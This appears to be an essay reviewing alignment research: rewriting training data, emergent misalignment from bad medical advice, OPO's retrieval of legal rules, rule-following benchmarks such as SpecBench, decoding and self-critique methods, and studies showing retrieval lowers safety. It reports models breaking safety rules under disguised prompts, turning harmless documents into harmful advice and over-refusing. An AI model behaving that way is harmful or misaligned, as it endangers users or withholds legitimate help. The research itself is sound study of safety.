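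In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let the model rewrite its own training data. The model attempts each of about 48,000 mathematics problems ten times, and if any attempts are correct, one of them replaces the reference solution. If all ten fail, the model reads the reference solution and is asked to solve the problem again "in your own way". The reference solution stays in the dataset only if these attempts fail too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 28,752 problems unaided and another 11,620 after reading the reference solution.

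With this method, Qwen averaged 30.33% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 23.23% after ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 19.14%, compared with 11.39%. Llama had scored 15.41% before fine-tuning, so training on the reference solutions had made it worse. In a separate test with a different training method, Zhao and colleagues found that the self-solved and the retold answers each raised scores by about two points, and both together by more than five. No stronger model wrote any of the new text, which makes familiarity a more plausible part of the explanation. But the method also checks every new solution against the correct result, which ReAlign does not do for mathematics.

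None of these studies tested ReAlign's data. Familiarity could explain some of its gains, since GPT-3.5's prose is probably more predictable to another language model than the terse human answers in GSM8K. However, GPT-3.5 also wrote the explanations that made Mistral worse. If those were just as predictable to Mistral, plain perplexity can't fully explain the results, though self-aligned perplexity might distinguish the explanations from ReAlign's answers. Checking this would only require running the untrained models over the original answers, the explanations and ReAlign's versions.

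### Keeping the format and replacing the content

Epifano's *Correct, Don't Delete* (September 2026) reversed ReAlign's approach by keeping the format of answers and replacing their content. The study examined emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data combined 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with as many ordinary chat answers. Epifano selected a quarter of the bad answers at random and left them in, deleted them or replaced them. To replace them, a Gemini model wrote accurate and safe answers to the same questions, with instructions to keep the original format and tone and to stay within 25% of the original length.

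Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct three times on each version of the data and asked the resulting models 56 open questions. A judge model rated 28.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned when the data was untouched, 26.8% after deletion and 19.5% after correction. When half of the bad answers were selected instead of a quarter, the rates were 26.3% after deletion and 14.1% after correction. Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on a Gemma model, and by 14.9 points when bad financial advice replaced the medical advice.

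The study has a control that the ReAlign experiments lack. Epifano had the rewriter reword a tenth of the bad answers while keeping their claims, and the misalignment rate was 29.6%, no better than with untouched data. Correcting the same answers lowered it to 24.8%. So rewording by a language model was not enough to reduce misalignment, though that outcome is very different from accuracy in mathematics. Some of the benefit of correction also came from adding good medical data. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions, the rate fell to 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion and correction. Each condition had only three training runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

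## How does Align on the Fly apply rules without training, and do models then follow them?

OPO works only through the prompt, so what it can contribute depends on its rule memory. Xu and colleagues set out to align models with diverse and changing human values, but 953,747 of the 957,778 rules in the memory (99.6%) are provisions of Chinese law. The other 4,031 are moral rules: 655 from school textbooks, 2,376 from professional codes of conduct, and 1,000 that the researchers derived from NormBank, a dataset of social norms that apply in particular settings.

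### From question to prompt

One example in the paper is a question about school buses in Guangzhou. OPO first converts the question into an embedding, as it has already done with the rules. It then filters the legal rules by region, using a separate file that records the scope of each rule, so it can exclude local regulations from other places, such as Shanghai, before it compares embeddings.

OPO then uses Faiss, a library for fast similarity search, to find the remaining rules whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It puts the text of these rules into the prompt, labeled "supplementary information", along with the question and its multiple-choice options. The model picks one of the options.

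Although the method's full name is On-the-fly Preference Optimization, nothing in it is optimized. Optimization would mean adjusting something to improve a score, as fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters. OPO has no score to improve and collects no preferences. If M is the model, q the question and R(q) the retrieved rules, it simply replaces

answer = M(q)

with

answer = M(q, R(q))

This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common technique in which software finds documents relevant to a query and gives them to the model. OPO uses it to supply norms instead of the usual facts.

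### Five multiple-choice tests

Xu and colleagues tested OPO on 4,447 questions made by people and 675 generated by GPT-4. The human-made questions are divided into sets on law, basic morality and social morality, and the generated ones into sets on law and professional morality.

Xu and colleagues drew rules at random from the memory and had GPT-4 write a question based on each. GPT-4 then checked the questions' quality, and the researchers kept only those it rated as perfect. This method makes it easy to produce a new test whenever the rules change, but it also means that GPT-4 wrote and checked two of the tests it later took.

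Each of 15 models answered the questions with and without retrieval. With retrieval, GPT-4's score rose from 57.21% to 62.25% on the human-made law questions and from 84.43% to 94.65% on the 411 generated ones. It reached 97.81% on the generated questions with oracle rules, meaning the prompt contained the exact rule behind each question. OPO's own search added 42 correct answers, about three quarters of the 55 that oracle rules added, so the search evidently works well when the memory contains a rule that settles the question.

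With retrieved rules, all 15 models scored higher on both sets of generated questions. On the human-made questions, however, six models scored lower on basic morality and two scored lower on law. Perhaps the models already knew most of the basic morality they needed, and loosely related rules only distracted them.

The generated sets favour OPO because every question comes from a rule in the memory. They are a fair test of the search, but the human-made questions are a better guide to how much OPO helps with questions that weren't written to fit its rules. On the human-made law set, GPT-4's gain was half as large, and it still got nearly 38% of the answers wrong. A legal question may depend on several provisions together, or on how a court would apply one of them to unusual facts. A similarity search finds rules on the same subject as the question, but those rules may not decide the answer.

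Xu and colleagues acknowledge that OPO slows the model down, that its retrieval is imperfect, and that its legal rules are all Chinese. Laws from one country aren't enough to test whether one model can serve countries with different laws.

### Knowing a rule and following it

Picking the right option in these tests shows that a model can identify what a rule requires, but not that it will follow the rule. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate what the tests measure when they describe running them, on their code page, as "evaluating the safety" of a model. A model might correctly answer that an unlicensed school bus is illegal, and then help an operator write an advertisement for one. In the tests, the user wants the right answer, and the rule helps the model find it. OPO's experiments don't cover conversations in which a rule conflicts with what the user wants.

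In *Reasoning over Boundaries*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) later tested whether models follow written rules by putting the rules in the prompt and judging the models' answers. Their benchmark, SpecBench, has 1,500 prompts and 103 rules for five uses of a chatbot, such as telling stories to children or planning trips. About half the rules concern safety, and the rest cover helpfulness, format and the like. Two thirds of the prompts are attempts to get the model to break a safety rule, often in disguised wording.

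GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer complied with each rule that applied. An answer that broke any safety rule scored zero. Otherwise its score was

s = 0.3 + 0.7b

where b is the share of the other applicable rules that it followed. An answer that broke no safety rule and followed half of the others would therefore score 0.65.

| Model | Average score | Answers breaking no safety rule | Other rules followed |
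|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51.03% | 64.27% | 70.58% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning before it answers | 57.32% | 70.00% | 73.76% |
| Qwen3-14B, with Align3 | 62.92% | 76.40% | 74.84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.20% | 78.87% | 82.69% |
| GPT-5-chat | 82.14% | 93.73% | 82.54% |

Qwen3-14B broke at least one safety rule in about 36% of its answers, even though the prompt contained all the rules for the task. The violations therefore came from failing to apply the rules rather than failing to retrieve them. The rate would be lower in ordinary use, where fewer people try to provoke a violation. GPT-5-chat, a stronger model, broke a safety rule in about 6% of its answers, so the high rate is not inherent to putting rules in prompts.

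Zhang and colleagues propose Align3, a method in which a model reasons about the rules in three stages. The model first works out how to be as helpful as possible under the rules on behaviour. Near the end of its reasoning, it receives the safety rules and corrects its plan. It then checks the plan against all the rules before it answers. Align3 raised Qwen3-14B's safety figure by 6.4 percentage points over ordinary reasoning and lengthened its output by less than a fifth.

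A model could also avoid breaking safety rules by refusing everything. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, broke no safety rule in 79.33% of its answers, slightly more than GPT-4.1, but followed only 27.30% of the other rules. Tests of whether models obey rules therefore have to measure helpfulness too.

### Making a principle count for more

OPAD, the method of *On-the-Fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, also starts from the observation that models often only partly follow a principle in the prompt. The developer supplies a principle, and OPAD strengthens its influence on each token of the answer. It uses no rule memory or retrieval.

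At each step the model calculates the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the principle in the prompt and once without it. OPAD then favours the tokens that the principle made more likely. Leaving out a term for the previous token, the new probability of a token y is proportional to

π_c(y) × [π_c(y) / π(y)]^(1/β)

Here π_c(y) is the token's probability with the principle, π(y) is its probability without it, and β is a setting that weakens the principle's effect as β increases. For example, a principle of caution might lower the probability of starting with "Yes" from 0.5 to 0.4 and raise that of "Perhaps" from 0.1 to 0.2. With the principle only in the prompt, "Yes" is still more likely. With β = 1, OPAD gives "Yes" a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and "Perhaps" a weight of 0.2 × 2 = 0.40, so the answer begins with "Perhaps". With β = 2, the weights are about 0.36 and 0.28,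 so the answer begins with "Yes".

The main tests compared OPAD with only putting the principle in the prompt. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 Turbo judged OPAD's answers better in 38.3% of cases and the prompted ones better in 22.3%, and the rest were ties. OPAD's advantage was larger for personalized principles, such as behaving like an experienced researcher. On these, another judge model favored OPAD by 56.0% to 7.5% with the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. OPAD's lead was smaller with the 33-billion-parameter version, at 39.5% to 12.5%, which is consistent with larger models needing less help to follow instructions.

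OPAD calculates everything twice, which roughly doubles the time per token, from 0.037 to 0.073 seconds for Vicuna-7B. Its developers also warn that strict adherence to a principle can make answers formulaic, and when they lowered β to 0.5 on the personalized tasks, OPAD lost more comparisons than it won. Many of these principles concern manner more than conduct, so the results are weak evidence of whether OPAD would make a model obey a law. Combining OPAD with OPO's retrieval would add another risk, because OPAD would amplify a wrongly retrieved rule just as it would the right one.

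### Checking an answer against the rules

Another approach, *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has the model check its answer after writing it. The model answers with a list of principles in its prompt, then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, the model criticizes the answer and revises it. Otherwise it keeps the answer, which saves time and avoids making a good answer worse. Bell and colleagues found that this worked better than prompting alone and was especially good at reducing rare but serious violations. They conclude that models are better at recognizing violations in their own answers than at avoiding them. If so, OPO's multiple-choice tests measure the easier skill.

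*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest later relative of OPO, a method based on articles of the French penal code. Where OPO searches a large memory, Statutory AI has a model sort each prompt into one or more of five themes: discrimination, violence, fraud, disclosure of confidential information, and abuse of vulnerable people. The researchers chose a short list of articles for each theme by hand. The model being tested answers the prompt without guidance, reads the articles for the prompt's themes, and criticizes its answer by asking whether it could lead to a violation, "even minimally". It then writes a new answer.

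Delage and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They compared it with the critique-and-revision part of Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method that uses purpose-written principles instead of laws. GPT-5 judged the answers.

| Model | Harmful at first | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
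| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |
| Qwen 30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |

These results are much more relevant to safety than exam scores, because the judge looked at what the models wrote for users who wanted something harmful. But the law may not explain all of the improvement. Statutory AI's revision step also included an instruction to leave out anything that could encourage harmful, unethical or illegal actions, even in fiction. That instruction would probably have removed a good deal of harmful content without any penal code. The tests also left out prompts that fitted none of the five themes, for which the method has no articles.

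Companies also use written rules at run time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two models, released in October 2025, that take a developer's policy and a piece of content and judge whether the content complies. A video-game forum could use one to find posts about cheating, for example, and could change its definition of cheating without retraining the model. Xu and colleagues claim the same advantage for OPO, but here a separate model enforces the rules, so it matters less whether the chatbot itself follows them. OpenAI developed the approach for its own products, where a similar tool has used as much as 16% of all computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI warns that the method is slow and expensive to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

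### Can retrieved text make a model less safe?

Giving a chatbot reliable documents to read before it answers can make it less safe. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

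Dangerous documents explain only a small part of this. About 95% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer to the question, and with those sets Llama-3-8B's rate was still 7.9%. The models sometimes turned harmless information into harmful advice, for example by using a passage about police GPS trackers to explain how to evade pursuit. They also sometimes added harmful information that wasn't in the documents, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, carries over poorly to a task that looks like summarizing. Even one document changed the models' behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse.

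*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), a newer study, qualifies this result. It tested five models under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the harmful answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models were least safe when the documents included the answer and safest with random documents, so a longer prompt alone doesn't seem to cause the drop in safety. With on-topic documents that lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as with no documents, or safer. Phi-4 was slightly less safe, and Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly less safe. Asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen refused when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it wrote that they lacked the information, then listed steps anyway.

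Neither study retrieved laws or moral rules, and a text that forbids something might well make a model more careful. Statutory AI's results suggest this, although its models also received explicit instructions to remove harmful content. OPO instead offers its rules as supplementary information. A penal provision often has to describe an offence in order to ban it, so a model that treats the provision as background could in principle misuse it. Testing a model with OPO's rules and harmful requests, instead of exam questions, would show which effect is stronger.

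### Who chooses the rules, and which rule wins?

OPO's designers avoided writing a moral code, but they still had to decide which sources to include. Since nearly all of the memory is Chinese law, public authorities in China wrote almost all of the rules. Law is a sensible source for legal questions but a poorer guide to morals, since plenty of cruel or dishonest acts are lawful and some laws are unjust. In later work, Bell and colleagues take no position on which principles are right, OpenAI leaves the policy to the developer, and Delage and colleagues picked the articles by hand.

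Rules can also conflict. A professional code may require a counsellor to keep a client's secret while a law requires the counsellor to report a danger to a child. OPO could retrieve both, but their similarity to the question would not determine which should take priority. *SoFA* (2024) addresses part of this problem by training models to prioritize and follow rules supplied at run time. This is less simple than OPO, though developers would only need to train the general skill once, rather than train the model on each new rule.

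Even a single rule needs interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on theories of how courts read statutes and aims to make models apply written principles more consistently. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, quoting the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models: clear rules are predictable but "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgment can adapt to new ones. A larger rule memory leaves fewer gaps but can't remove them all. A plain similarity search also can't detect a gap, because it always finds a closest match, even if that rule has little to do with the question.
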